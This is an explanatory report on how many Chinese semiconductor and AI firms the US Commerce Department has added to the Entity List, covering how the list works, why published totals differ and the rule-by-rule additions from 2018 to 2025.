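# How many Chinese chip and AI firms the United States has put on the Entity List

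## What does an Entity List addition mean, and why do the totals differ?

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's register of foreign companies, universities, government bodies and individuals to which goods, software and technology covered by US export rules can be sent only with a licence. It included 218 Chinese entities in 2018 and 787 at the end of 2023, counting those in Hong Kong, according to *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls*, a 2024 licensing paper by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the list. The total had passed 1,000 by the end of 2025, according to *2025*, a review of that year's sanctions and export controls by the consultancy AlixPartners. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found no additions for any country between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, so the total cannot have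 grown in the first months of 2026. Chinese organisations make up roughly a third of the list, which the risk-data firm Kharon put at more than 3,400 entities in September 2025.

All of these numbers include entities that are not chip or AI firms. The Chinese part of the list includes universities, trading companies that BIS accuses of buying parts for Iran's drones, and the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau and 19 bodies under it. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2023), a tally by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts the bureau and each of those bodies separately. To get a chip or AI total, someone has to pick out the relevant firms by hand.

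### What a listing does

BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The grounds for listing are now much broader. Under the current regulation, BIS may list a foreign party when it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS can also list a firm that has done nothing itself if the firm's government persistently prevents on-site checks.

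The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body chaired by the Commerce Department, makes the decisions. The State, Defense and Energy departments also sit on it, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add an entry, but removing or changing one takes a unanimous vote. The committee normally has 30 days to vote on a proposal, and a department that disagrees with the outcome can take it to two higher interagency boards and then to the President. A listed firm may ask for removal, but the export rules give it no right to appeal a refusal. Because one department can block a removal in the committee, adding a firm is much easier than removing one, which is presumably one reason the total has kept rising.

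Sellers need a licence to supply a listed firm with the items specified in its entry, which are often all items covered by US export rules. This applies even if the firm is only a purchaser or intermediary and someone else will use the goods. BIS's rules also exclude almost all licence exceptions, which otherwise let exporters ship without applying for a licence.

Each entry also states how officials will treat a licence application. Most carry a presumption of denial, meaning that officials expect to refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Others get case-by-case review. Sichuan University has that treatment for all items, and BIS has approved components for tumour and hepatitis therapies at its hospital. The agencies set more complicated policies for Huawei and the chip foundry SMIC in 2019 and 2020, which also allow some case-by-case decisions. A flat "policy of denial"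 is stricter than a presumption. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), a BIS rule from March of that year, applied a presumption of denial to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a policy of denial to the subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. BIS describes the list as "not an embargo", and exporters have continued to win licences to supply some listed firms.

US export rules ordinarily apply to goods that leave the United States and to foreign goods that contain enough American content. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods that a foreign factory makes with certain US technology, software or equipment, even if the finished product contains no American parts. This covers a great many chips because, as CNAS points out, nearly all the world's chip production uses US tools and software. BIS applies the rule to particular firms by adding a footnote to their entries.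 Footnote 1 marks Huawei and its affiliates, footnote 4 marks mostly supercomputing and AI organisations, and footnote 5, which dates from December 2024, marks firms involved in making advanced chips.

The footnotes can extend licence requirements to a listed firm's indirect suppliers. Under footnote 4, a foreign seller needs a licence if its product will help to develop or produce any part, component or equipment that the listed firm makes, buys or orders. In a similar example from BIS, a company must apply for a licence if it knows its test equipment will help a foreign customer make products bound for Huawei, even though Huawei never receives the equipment. The rule also covered items of no obvious strategic interest, and approved applications related to Huawei included exercise equipment and office furniture. Most listed firms have no footnote. Of the 140 entities in BIS's *Additions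 and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), nine got footnote 5, but a simple count gives them the same weight as the other 131.

Country-wide controls, by contrast, restrict particular items for every buyer in China, listed or not. The main example is the October 2022 rules on advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment. BIS describes the Entity List as a backstop to these rules, adding licence requirements on less advanced technology for named firms. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the most recent example, a rule of 19 November 2026 that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that rent out significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. A Chinese AI company can therefore lose access to the best American chips without being on the Entity List, so the number of listed firms is a poor measure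 of how many firms the controls affect.

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is separate from the Entity List. It restricts Pentagon contracts, and Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* explains that it does not automatically block exports. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to this list on 8 June 2026.

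### Why a later count can be lower than an earlier one

CNAS counted 603 Chinese persons (individuals and organisations) in data to 31 December 2022. BIS counted 787 at the end of 2023. The Japanese bank MUFG counted 714 on 11 April 2024, 73 fewer than BIS's earlier total.

The totals most likely differ because the sources count differently. MUFG removes duplicates, dates each entity from its first listing and leaves out entries with no effective date. Both MUFG and CNAS count subsidiaries as well as parents, and CNAS counts them separately even when they share an entry. BIS says its figure of 787 includes Hong Kong but does not otherwise explain how it was calculated.

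The undated entries probably matter most for the early years. An earlier MUFG chart shows only 75 Chinese entities in December 2017, while BIS's figure for 2018 is 218. According to CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (January 2026), the first Trump administration added an average of 110 entities a year across all countries between 2017 and 2019, so new listings can hardly account for the gap of 143. MUFG's own figures are also slightly inconsistent. Its 2024 total includes 305 Chinese additions under Trump and 319 under Biden, which leaves 90 from before 2017, but the earlier chart shows only 75 at the end of 2017.

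| Date | Chinese total | Source | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 75 | MUFG | No duplicates or undated entries; Hong Kong included |
| 2018 | 218 | BIS | Hong Kong included; method otherwise unstated |
| 31 December 2022 | 603 | CNAS | Every subsidiary separate; Hong Kong included |
| July 2023 | 593 | MUFG | As for December 2017 |
| 31 December 2023 | 787 | BIS | As for 2018 |
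| 11 April 2024 | 714 | MUFG | As for December 2017 |
| September 2025 | about 1,300 | WireScreen, in CNAS | Chinese persons under Entity List restrictions |
| End of 2025 | more than 1,000 | AlixPartners | Individuals and entities |

The number rose from 218 to 787, an increase of 261 percent, but BIS wrote that it "increased over 300 percent". Elsewhere in the same paper, BIS correctly wrote that it more than tripled. The mistake may come from dividing one figure by the other, since 787 is 361 percent of 218.

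A single announcement can produce several totals. On 25 March 2025, BIS said in a press release, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), that it had added 80 entities. The two rules behind the announcement add 12 entries and, in BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025), 70 entries, for a total of 82. The totals differ because two organisations have addresses in both China and Iran, as Mondaq's *The Trump Administration Targets China, Iran and Pakistan* explains. Each is listed under both countries, so the 70 entries cover 68 organisations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 82 More Entities* uses the higher total and counts 53 entities in China, 11 from the first rule and 42 from the second. The 53 do not include Inspur Taiwan, a subsidiary of the Chinese group Inspur, because BIS lists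 it under Taiwan.

Inspur also shows how the total changes when companies are counted instead of entries. Six of the 12 entities in the first rule are its subsidiaries, but the parent, Inspur Group, had been on the list since March 2023, so those six add nothing to a count of parent companies. BIS names subsidiaries individually because a listing has not automatically covered the companies a listed firm owns. The affiliates rule would change this, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. Large groups therefore raise the number of entries, especially Huawei, which has many affiliates. Some of those affiliates are outside China, from France to Chile, as The Wire China noted in 2020, and a count by address excludes them.

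Aliases should not add to a total, but a careless count of names will include them. The entry for one Inspur subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, has eight aliases and 19 addresses, five of them in Hong Kong. Three of the addresses are No. 1036 on Inspur Road, Wave Road and Langchao Road, which look like renderings of the same street name. Some entries are only addresses, which BIS has been able to list without naming a company since 2024 where it sees a high risk of diversion.

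Hong Kong complicates the count mainly in older data. Until December 2020, a firm with addresses in both Hong Kong and mainland China had an entry under each. BIS's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) then merged the Hong Kong entries into the Chinese ones. In its 2026 edition, CNAS counts such a firm once in the text but keeps both listings in the accompanying data file, so adding up the rows gives a higher total than CNAS reports.

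Because BIS sometimes removes entities, the number on the list at a given date can differ from the number added over a period. ZTE, the telecoms equipment maker, joined the list in 2016 and left a year later after pleading guilty to export violations, so it belongs in a count of additions but not in a count of today's list. In November 2025, BIS removed one entity listed under China and six aliases of another, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025). An entity listed under China need not be Chinese-owned. Caixin's report on the removal (2025) connects it with Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of components.

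Whether a count uses the date a rule took effect or the date it was published makes less difference. The first of the March 2025 rules took effect on 25 March and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 28 March. The December 2024 rule took effect on 2 December and was published on 5 December. A lag of a few days can change monthly counts, but it changes annual counts only when a rule takes effect in one year and is published in the next.

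### Which entries count as chips or AI

The Entity List does not classify entities by industry. The most explicit attempt to do so is *United States Entity List*, which Jeremy Ney wrote for Harvard's Belfer Center in February 2021. The project started from the Commerce Department's raw data, grouped subsidiaries under their parents by hand, and used Federal Register notices and secondary research to assign each entity to a sector. It counted 58 Chinese parent companies added in 2019. For 2020 it gives a figure of 180 Chinese "companies", most of them in technology and surveillance, but it is unclear whether these are also parents, so the two figures do not establish that additions tripled.

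Counts can differ depending on whether they sort firms by line of business or by the government's reason for listing them. SenseTime is an AI company, but BIS listed it in October 2019 over human rights abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. CNAS sorts by the reason given in the Federal Register notice and counts a listing with two reasons under both, so its categories can add up to more than the total. A chip and AI count that used this method would include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in both categories, since BIS cites its work on large AI models and advanced computing chips. Stated reasons can also be vague. In the December 2024 rule, BIS describes all the entities together as being involved in advanced chips "and/or" chipmaking equipment, "and/or" supporting China's policy of fusing military and civilian industry.

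From here on, the yearly figures count the entries that each Federal Register rule lists under the destination China. They include Hong Kong, and a firm listed under both China and Hong Kong before December 2020 counts once. They exclude Chinese-owned units listed under Taiwan, Japan or any other destination. An entry counts as chips or AI when the rule gives that work as a reason for the listing. AI firms that BIS listed over surveillance in Xinjiang appear separately rather than being left out, because they include some of China's best-known AI companies.

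## Which Chinese chip and AI firms were added from 2018 to 2022?

From 2018 to 2022 BIS added at least 50 Chinese organisations that work on chips, supercomputers or AI chips. It also added 74 Huawei companies in mainland China and Hong Kong, and at least 16 companies that it accused of helping with surveillance in Xinjiang, some of them leading AI developers. BIS made these additions through ten rules.

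| Took effect | Total added | In China | Main names | Reason BIS gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2018 | 1 | 1 | Fujian Jinhua | New memory-chip capacity, probably using US technology, that threatened US suppliers |
| 16 May 2019 | 69 | 42 | Huawei, HiSilicon | Alleged breaches of Iran sanctions |
| 24 June 2019 | 5 | 5 | Sugon, Hygon, Wuxi Jiangnan | Supercomputing for the military |
| 19 August 2019 | 46 | 22 | More Huawei affiliates | Risk of acting for Huawei |
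| 9 October 2019 | 28 | 28 | Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek | Human rights abuses in Xinjiang |
| 5 June 2020 | 9 | 9 | CloudWalk, NetPosa, Intellifusion | Human rights abuses in Xinjiang |
| 17 August 2020 | 38 | 10 | Huawei's cloud units | Risk of acting for Huawei |
| 18 December 2020 | 77 | 60 | SMIC (DJI is in the same rule) | For SMIC, ties to China's military industry |
| 8 April 2021 | 7 | 7 | Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics | Supercomputers for the military |
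| 16 December 2022 | 36 | 35 | YMTC, Cambricon, SMEE | Military modernisation, including through AI chips; risk of passing goods to listed firms |

BIS's reasons for listing firms changed over the period. It first listed a memory maker accused of copying an American rival, then listed Huawei over Iran. From June 2019, military use was the usual reason for listing chip and computing firms, and by the end of 2022 BIS was citing work on AI chips. It also continued to use older reasons, listing two small Tianjin companies over stolen trade secrets in December 2020.

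### Chips and AI as a share of each year's additions

None of the yearly totals below is complete, so each is a minimum.

| Year | All Chinese additions | Chips, supercomputing and AI chips | Huawei | Companies listed over surveillance in Xinjiang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | at least 45 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | at least 97, fewer than 126 | 5 | 64 | 8 |
| 2020 | at least 90, fewer than 245 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
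| 2021 | at least 7 | at least 7 | 0 | not counted |
| 2022 | at least 35 | at least 26 | 0 | at least 1 |

The 2018 figure combines Fujian Jinhua with the 44 Chinese entities in BIS's August rule, *Addition of Certain Entities; and Modification of Entry on the Entity List* (2018). The 2021 and 2022 figures cover only the rules in the first table, so they cannot be used to calculate what share of each year's listings were chip and AI firms.

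The gaps for 2019 and 2020 have known limits. BIS's *Published 2019* (2019) summarises every rule of that year, but two of them, which added 29 entities, mix Chinese and other entities without a breakdown by country. BIS's *Published 2020* (2020) has the same gap for four rules, which added 155 entities. One of the four, from June 2020, added 24 entities under China, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom only, so the true figure for 2020 is presumably well above 90.

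MUFG counted 305 Chinese additions in Trump's first term. On the figures above, at least 142 of them were made in 2018 and 2019, which leaves at most 163 for 2020. By this rough check, the Belfer Center's count of 180 Chinese companies for 2020 looks too high, unless MUFG left out subsidiaries that share an entry with their parent.

Subsidiaries affect the count in two of these rules. The August 2018 rule added eight organisations and 36 institutions under them, and BIS counted all 44. One of the eight was the 13th research institute of CETC, the state-owned defence electronics group. The institute's single entry covered 12 subsidiaries, including Bowei Integrated Circuits and North China Integrated Circuit Corporation. If firms are classified by line of business, Chinese chip firms were therefore on the list three months before Fujian Jinhua. The yearly totals here follow BIS and count each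 subsidiary.

The count of 26 for 2022 includes five chip firms, among them YMTC, for which BIS gave other reasons. Counting strictly by the stated reason would give 21.

### Fujian Jinhua and Huawei

BIS's October 2018 rule added one company, Fujian Jinhua, which was close to finishing a large factory for DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. The Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) argued that this extra capacity, probably built on American technology, threatened the long-term viability of US suppliers. The company was also accused of stealing intellectual property from the American memory maker Micron. Lawder's *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua* (2018), for Reuters, reported that officials worried cheap Chinese memory would drive out American chipmakers that also supply the US military.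 Later listings mostly concerned what the Chinese military might do with the technology, rather than the survival of American suppliers.

Before Huawei was listed in May 2019, federal prosecutors in New York had charged it on 13 counts, including supplying American goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a licence. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited that indictment as grounds for listing Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States. BIS argued that Huawei would otherwise use the affiliates to get round the restrictions.

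Of the 69 companies, 36 were in mainland China, six in Hong Kong and 27 elsewhere. They included several units of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip designer, but also a small lender and two training companies. The reason BIS gave was unrelated to chips, so Huawei has its own column in the yearly table. If Huawei counted as a chip company, the 2019 figure would rise from 5 to 69.

The second batch, in August 2019, added 46 Huawei affiliates, 22 of them in China. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gave three of the 22 their own entries and listed the other 19 under Huawei's. It also moved three affiliates that already had their own entries into Huawei's, so the number of Chinese entries did not change.

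In August 2020, BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) added a third batch of 38 affiliates. Ten were in mainland China and Hong Kong, and nearly all of those were cloud-computing units. The rule also ended a temporary general licence that had let some existing business with Huawei continue. The three batches total 153 companies, 79 of them outside China.

### The foreign-product rule for Huawei

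Huawei could still get advanced chips after the listing. HiSilicon could send its designs to a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) outside the United States and buy the finished chips. If the chips contained little American content, US rules did not cover the sale, even though the foundry relied on American tools.

BIS tried to close this route in May 2020 with *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), an interim rule that created footnote 1. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Addressing Foreign-Produced Direct Products* (2020) describes the target as chips made abroad with US software or technology. The rule applied in two situations:

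- Huawei had developed or produced the item, and the item was the direct product of certain US technology or software.
- A foreign plant had made the item from Huawei's own technology or software, and the plant, or a major part of it, was itself the product of US technology.

In both cases the seller needed a licence if it knew the item was going to Huawei. But both conditions depended on Huawei's own work, so a standard chip that another company had designed could still go to Huawei, even if the same foundry made it on the same machines.

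The August 2020 rule removed that condition, so the second test covered items from a plant that depended on US technology "no matter from whose design". The rule also applied to Huawei's indirect suppliers, as footnote 4 later did for other firms. BIS wanted to stop Huawei from using foundries' design rules to make its own chipsets. It also thought the May version was unfair to companies whose comparable products already needed a licence.

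Companies objected that chip supply chains are long and that they could not trace everything their customers bought. BIS replied that its existing "know your customer" guidance set out how much checking it expected. One industry association asked BIS to exempt older analogue and radio chips of the 28, 65 and 130 nanometre generations, which it considered much less important for security. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction, but it agreed to consider products for 4G and older networks case by case.

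This change almost certainly affected Huawei's access to chips more than the same rule's addition of ten Chinese affiliates did, but a count of additions includes only the affiliates.

### Supercomputers and surveillance

The June 2019 group was the first in the table that BIS listed for military computing. According to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), three organisations led China's work on exascale computers, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. Two of them, the server maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, were new to the list. The third, the National University of Defense Technology, had been on it since 2015, when BIS concluded that the university's supercomputers probably supported simulations of nuclear explosions. The university had since used another name and four unlisted addresses to buy goods, and BIS now added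 those addresses to its entry.

The evidence against two of the five organisations was fairly direct. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers, and a research institute of the People's Liberation Army owned Wuxi Jiangnan. BIS listed the other three because of their links to Sugon. Sugon owned most of Higon, which had stakes in two chip companies in Chengdu. One of these designed server processors with the x86 architecture, which Intel and AMD also use. Its alias, Hygon, differs by one letter from the name of its parent, Higon. The five entries include 20 aliases in total.

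The October 2019 group is easy to miscount. BIS's October 2019 rule added 28 organisations, all in China, and Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Government Adds Chinese Governmental and Commercial Organizations to the Entity List* (2019) reports that BIS tied all of them to the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were the Xinjiang police bodies, and only eight were companies:

- Hikvision and Dahua, which make surveillance cameras
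- SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, known for facial recognition
- iFlytek, a speech-recognition company
- Xiamen Meiya Pico, which sells digital forensics tools
- Yixin Science and Technology

Counting the whole group as technology firms overstates their number by a factor of three and a half. The June 2020 rule added a similar but smaller mix of seven technology companies, a textile maker and a police forensics institute.

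In April 2021, BIS added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List: three chip designers (Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center) and the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. Only the three designers count as chip firms. BIS accused all seven of building supercomputers for China's military, its military modernisation or its weapons of mass destruction programmes.

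### SMIC and the 60 Chinese additions of December 2020

The published totals of 77, "over 70" and 60 for the December 2020 rule are all correct. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) added 77 entities under 78 entries because one company is listed under both France and the United Arab Emirates. Global Trade Magazine rounded 77 to "over 70" in its headline, *BIS Adds Over 70 New Entities to the Entity List, Including SMIC*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) counted 60 Chinese entities among the 77, which matches the rule's 59 names under China and one under Hong Kong.

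Most of the 60 had little to do with chips.

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| SMIC and related companies | 11 |
| Makers of microdevices in Tianjin | 2 |
| Research institutes of the China State Shipbuilding Corporation | 25 |
| Shipbuilders | 4 |
| Construction company | 1 |
| Universities | 5 |
| Individuals | 5 |
| Others, including the drone maker DJI | 7 |

BIS listed SMIC, which was China's largest foundry, because of China's military-civil fusion policy and evidence of dealings between SMIC and organisations in the Chinese military industry. BIS applied its strictest treatment only to equipment needed solely for chips of 10 nanometres and below, and considered licences for other items case by case. The yearly table includes SMIC and its affiliates, which are the 11 additions for 2020, because BIS justified its strictest treatment by the use of advanced chips in military modernisation.

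Two Tianjin companies, ROFS Microsystems and Tianjin Micro Nano Manufacturing, could raise the figure to 13. BIS listed them with Tianjin University and five people whom US prosecutors had charged in 2015 with economic espionage and stealing trade secrets from the American chip companies Avago and Skyworks. The allegations resemble those made against Fujian Jinhua two years before these listings.

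BIS listed the shipbuilding institutes because they had bought or tried to buy American goods for the Chinese military. It listed the four shipyards and the builder China Communications Construction Company because of China's claims in the South China Sea. BIS put DJI in a group of four companies that it linked to surveillance or genetic collection in China, or to exports that helped repressive governments abroad, though DJI often appears in accounts of military technology controls.

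### The two steps of late 2022

In October 2022, BIS introduced the country-wide controls on advanced chips and tightened the restrictions on 28 organisations already on the list. It attached footnote 4 to their entries, which brought them under a foreign direct product rule similar to Huawei's. The 28 included all five organisations added in June 2019, all seven added in April 2021, and five of the eight companies added in October 2019, including SenseTime and Megvii but not Hikvision.

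This was a large change for a company such as Phytium. Its 2021 listing had not by itself stopped a foreign foundry from making its processors with American tools, but now the foundry needed a US licence. The tightening added no firms to the list, so it does not appear in any count of additions. Two of the 28, New H3C Semiconductor and the graphics-chip maker Jingjia Micro, had joined the list in late 2021 under other rules, so the count of seven for that year is a minimum.

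The December 2022 additions followed directly from the October controls. Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 36 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2022) connects most of them to the effort to keep advanced chip technology from China. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) lists 35 of the 36 entities under China and one, a YMTC subsidiary, under Japan.

Of the 35, BIS described 21 as major developers, makers or sellers of AI chips and gave them footnote 4 from the start. Reuters' *Chinese companies added to U.S. entity list* also refers to 21 "major" players in the sector. That count makes the group sound broader than it was, because ten of the 21 have the name of one company, the AI-chip designer Cambricon, and seven others have names linking them to CETC or its 28th research institute. Those seven include a cybersecurity institute and an electronic equipment company. The remaining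 four include the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The 21 probably have six or fewer parent organisations.

BIS listed the 21 for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods to support military modernisation, and pointed to their ties with government bodies that serve the armed forces. It had listed the shipbuilding institutes in 2020 on much the same legal ground, but this time it also treated work on AI chips as a reason for concern.

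Another five of the 35 were chip firms. BIS said that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which makes chipmaking machines, and a Shanghai chip research centre had also sought American goods for military modernisation. It listed the foundry PXW because the company might pass goods to a firm already on the list. It gave a similar reason for listing the memory maker YMTC and a related company in Hefei, naming Huawei and Hikvision as possible recipients. BIS had originally listed Huawei over Iran and Hikvision over Xinjiang, so listings unrelated to chips became the basis for restricting one of China's main memory makers.

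The other nine Chinese additions included companies that BIS linked to hypersonic weapons and missile parts, a supplier of electronics for Iranian drones, and the surveillance company Tiandy.

BIS moved YMTC to the Entity List from its Unverified List, a separate register of firms that officials have been unable to confirm as legitimate. On the same day, BIS removed 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after successful checks. Those removals do not affect the number of firms on the Entity List.

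The December rule also gave separate entries to the 12 subsidiaries of CETC's 13th institute. These subsidiaries had been on the list since August 2018, so counting their entries as additions would raise the rule's Chinese total from 35 to 47.

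## How many were added from 2023 to 2025, and why did additions stop?

In 2024, BIS added nearly 150 entries under China in three rules, most of them in one rule aimed at the Chinese chip industry. It added at least 110 more in 2025. From November 2025 through at least the end of June 2026, it published no additions for any country.

| Took effect | All entries | Under China | Main names or reasons |
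|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | not counted | at least 3 | Inspur, Loongson |
| 12 June 2023 | 50 | 31 | Pilot training, military modernisation, human rights abuses |
| October 2023 (two rules) | not counted | at least 3 | Biren, Moore Threads |
| 27 February 2024 | 7 | 1 | Diversion of US goods; censorship technology for Egypt |
| November 2024 | 46 | 11 | Most other entries in Russia and Turkey |
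| 2 December 2024 | 140 | at most 137 | Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 (two rules) | at least 17 | at least 15 | Sophgo, Zhipu AI |
| March 2025 (two rules) | 82 | 53 | Inspur subsidiaries, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
| 12 September 2025 | 32 | 23 | Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics |
| 8 October 2025 | 29 | 19 | Other entries in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates |

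A few of these entries list only an address. BIS's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), the November rule, includes four, and BIS added three more in October 2025.

| Year | Chinese additions | Chips, supercomputing and AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | at least 37 | at least 4 | Most of the March and October rules, and any others |
| 2024 | close to 150 in three rules | at most 137 in those rules | At least five other rules |
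| 2025 | at least 110 | at least 35 | Most of the rule that listed Zhipu AI, and any other January rules |

The 2023 figure is certainly far too low. MUFG's count of Chinese entities rose by 121 between July 2023 and April 2024, but the table includes only four additions from those months. Koren and Spicher found that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, or about ten rounds a year.

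The figures for 2024 and 2025 are more useful. Together they come to about 260 Chinese entries. That is compatible with the published totals, which grew from 787 at the end of 2023 to more than 1,000 at the end of 2025, although the methods differ.

### Inspur, Loongson, Biren and Moore Threads

BIS listed Inspur's parent company in March 2023 after concluding that it had acquired and tried to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation, according to Kharon. BIS also added Loongson, which designs processors, that month.

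BIS then added Biren and Moore Threads, which design graphics processors that can run AI software, in October 2023. It also tightened the country-wide controls on advanced chips that month. It had similarly paired new controls with listings in late 2022. The listings went further than the controls because they also limited what the two companies could buy to develop their own chips.

The June 2023 rule concerned the armed forces more than chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports to 43 Entities Restricted*, the reasons included training Chinese military pilots, a conspiracy to supply China's navy with American military-grade vessels, and buying items for human rights abuses. The headline figure is 43 entities, but the firm's country figures add up to 50, presumably because some organisations are listed under more than one country. Similarly, the February 2024 rule added two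 entities under seven entries in seven countries, according to the firm's *Entity List Export Restrictions Modified*, so only one entry was under China.

### The 140 entities of December 2024

In December 2024, BIS made the largest single addition of the three years, placing 140 entities under China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Its summary of the rule does not break them down by country or type of firm, but at least one must be under each of the other three countries, so at most 137 can be under China.

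The figure of 137 in the yearly table is an upper limit on the number of chip companies, because BIS's "and/or" wording allows for entities that did no chip work. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Export Controls* describes all of these entities as involved in developing and producing advanced chips, which is more than BIS's wording establishes.

The rule also changed 14 existing Chinese entries and added footnote 5 to seven of them. With the nine new entities that received it, the footnote applied to 16 entities.

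BIS issued the listings together with new controls on chipmaking equipment and two new foreign direct product rules. It also removed three entities from the Validated End-User programme, which lets approved facilities receive certain American goods without individual licences.

### Sophgo and Zhipu AI

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added 14 entities under China and two under Singapore. The best known is Sophgo, which BIS called an AI company. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025) accused the 16 of "acting at the behest of Beijing" to advance China's goal of making its own advanced chips. BIS was treating domestic chip production itself as the offence, whereas in earlier rules it had usually cited military customers or the risk that a company would pass goods on.

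A companion rule covered the foundries that make chips for such companies. It required them to get a licence to export certain advanced chips unless an approved designer vouched that the chip fell below the performance threshold, or an approved packaging company checked its transistor count. A foundry could also package the chip and check the count itself, if it did the packaging outside Macau and a group of restricted countries that includes China. Regulators seem to have reasoned that a list of names cannot stop a foundry from unknowingly making chips for a listed firm through an unlisted customer.

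The United States added Zhipu AI, which develops large language models, to the list in the same month under a separate rule. It is one addition in the yearly table, so counting any affiliates listed with it would raise the total.

### What the 80 additions of March 2025 contained

Only 11 of the 53 Chinese entries added in March 2025 were added because of AI or supercomputing, although the headline of BIS's announcement was about artificial intelligence and advanced computing. The 11 include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and five Inspur subsidiaries. The full breakdown combines the reasons in BIS's press release with the names in the rules.

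| Reason | Announced total | Under China |
|---|---|---|
| AI, supercomputers and AI chips | 12 | 11 |
| Military modernisation, including hypersonic weapons | 27 | 27 |
| Quantum technology | 7 | 7 |
| Sales connected with Huawei | 2 | 2 |
| Training Chinese military pilots | 10 | 3 |
| Drones and defence goods for Iran | 2 | 2 |
| Nuclear activities outside international safeguards | 13 | 1 |
| Ballistic missiles | 7 | 0 |
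| Total | 80 | 53 |

About half of the Chinese entries are for hypersonic weapons and related military work. One of the 53 is an individual, Mohammad Reza Rajabi, whom BIS listed with his trading company for trying to buy American goods for Iran.

Sorting by line of business could raise the chip total to 13, because it would add Chongqing Southwest Integrated Circuit Design, which is in the quantum group, and Xi'an Xiangteng Microelectronics, which is in the military group. Two electronics companies from Suzhou are harder to place. According to the press release, they sold products to listed parties, including Huawei, but BIS wrote in the rule that they sold to Chinese companies that supply such parties. Neither document includes an accusation that they made advanced chips.

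### The last two rules before the halt

Seven of the 23 Chinese entries in the September 2025 rule belong to a group around Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. BIS accused them of supplying China's military and security services, and cited their role in advanced computing and chip manufacturing. Shanghai Fudan and Sino IC Technology received footnote 4 designations because they help produce high-performance chips, including for AI. BIS also accused Shanghai Fudan of supplying technology to Russian military users.

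Two other companies, GMC Semiconductor and Jicun Semiconductor, had bought American chipmaking equipment for two SMIC subsidiaries without the necessary licence. The subsidiaries had been on the list since December 2020, so the 2025 listing is direct evidence that the earlier listing did not block all equipment. The yearly table counts both buyers as chip additions, for a total of nine. It leaves out four NetForward companies, three of which have "microelectronics" in their names, because BIS cited only a risk that they would pass goods to listed firms.

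The remaining ten Chinese entries show how mixed even a late rule could be:

- three biotechnology companies that BIS connected with a military medical academy
- three logistics firms accused of diverting goods to Iran's military and others
- two makers of engineering software
- two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of them linked to the high-altitude balloon programme

The September rule covers 29 organisations. BIS reported 32 entities because it again counted entries, and the rule lists Shanghai Fudan's Hong Kong company under three destinations and an Iranian-linked mail company under two.

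The October rule added 19 entries under China. The 2025 chip and AI figure includes none of them, which is another reason to treat it as a minimum.

BIS's figure of 142 additions in 2025 appears to leave out January. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists 82 additions in March, 32 in September and 29 in October, a total of 143, and one removal in November, which leaves 142. Including the 16 entities from January's Sophgo rule alone would bring gross additions to 159. BIS's figure also covers every country, and only 95 of the 143 additions were under China.

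### The affiliates rule

On 30 September 2025, BIS published the affiliates rule, which would have made the number of entries much less important. The rule automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms. BIS counted indirect holdings and combined the stakes of different listed owners.

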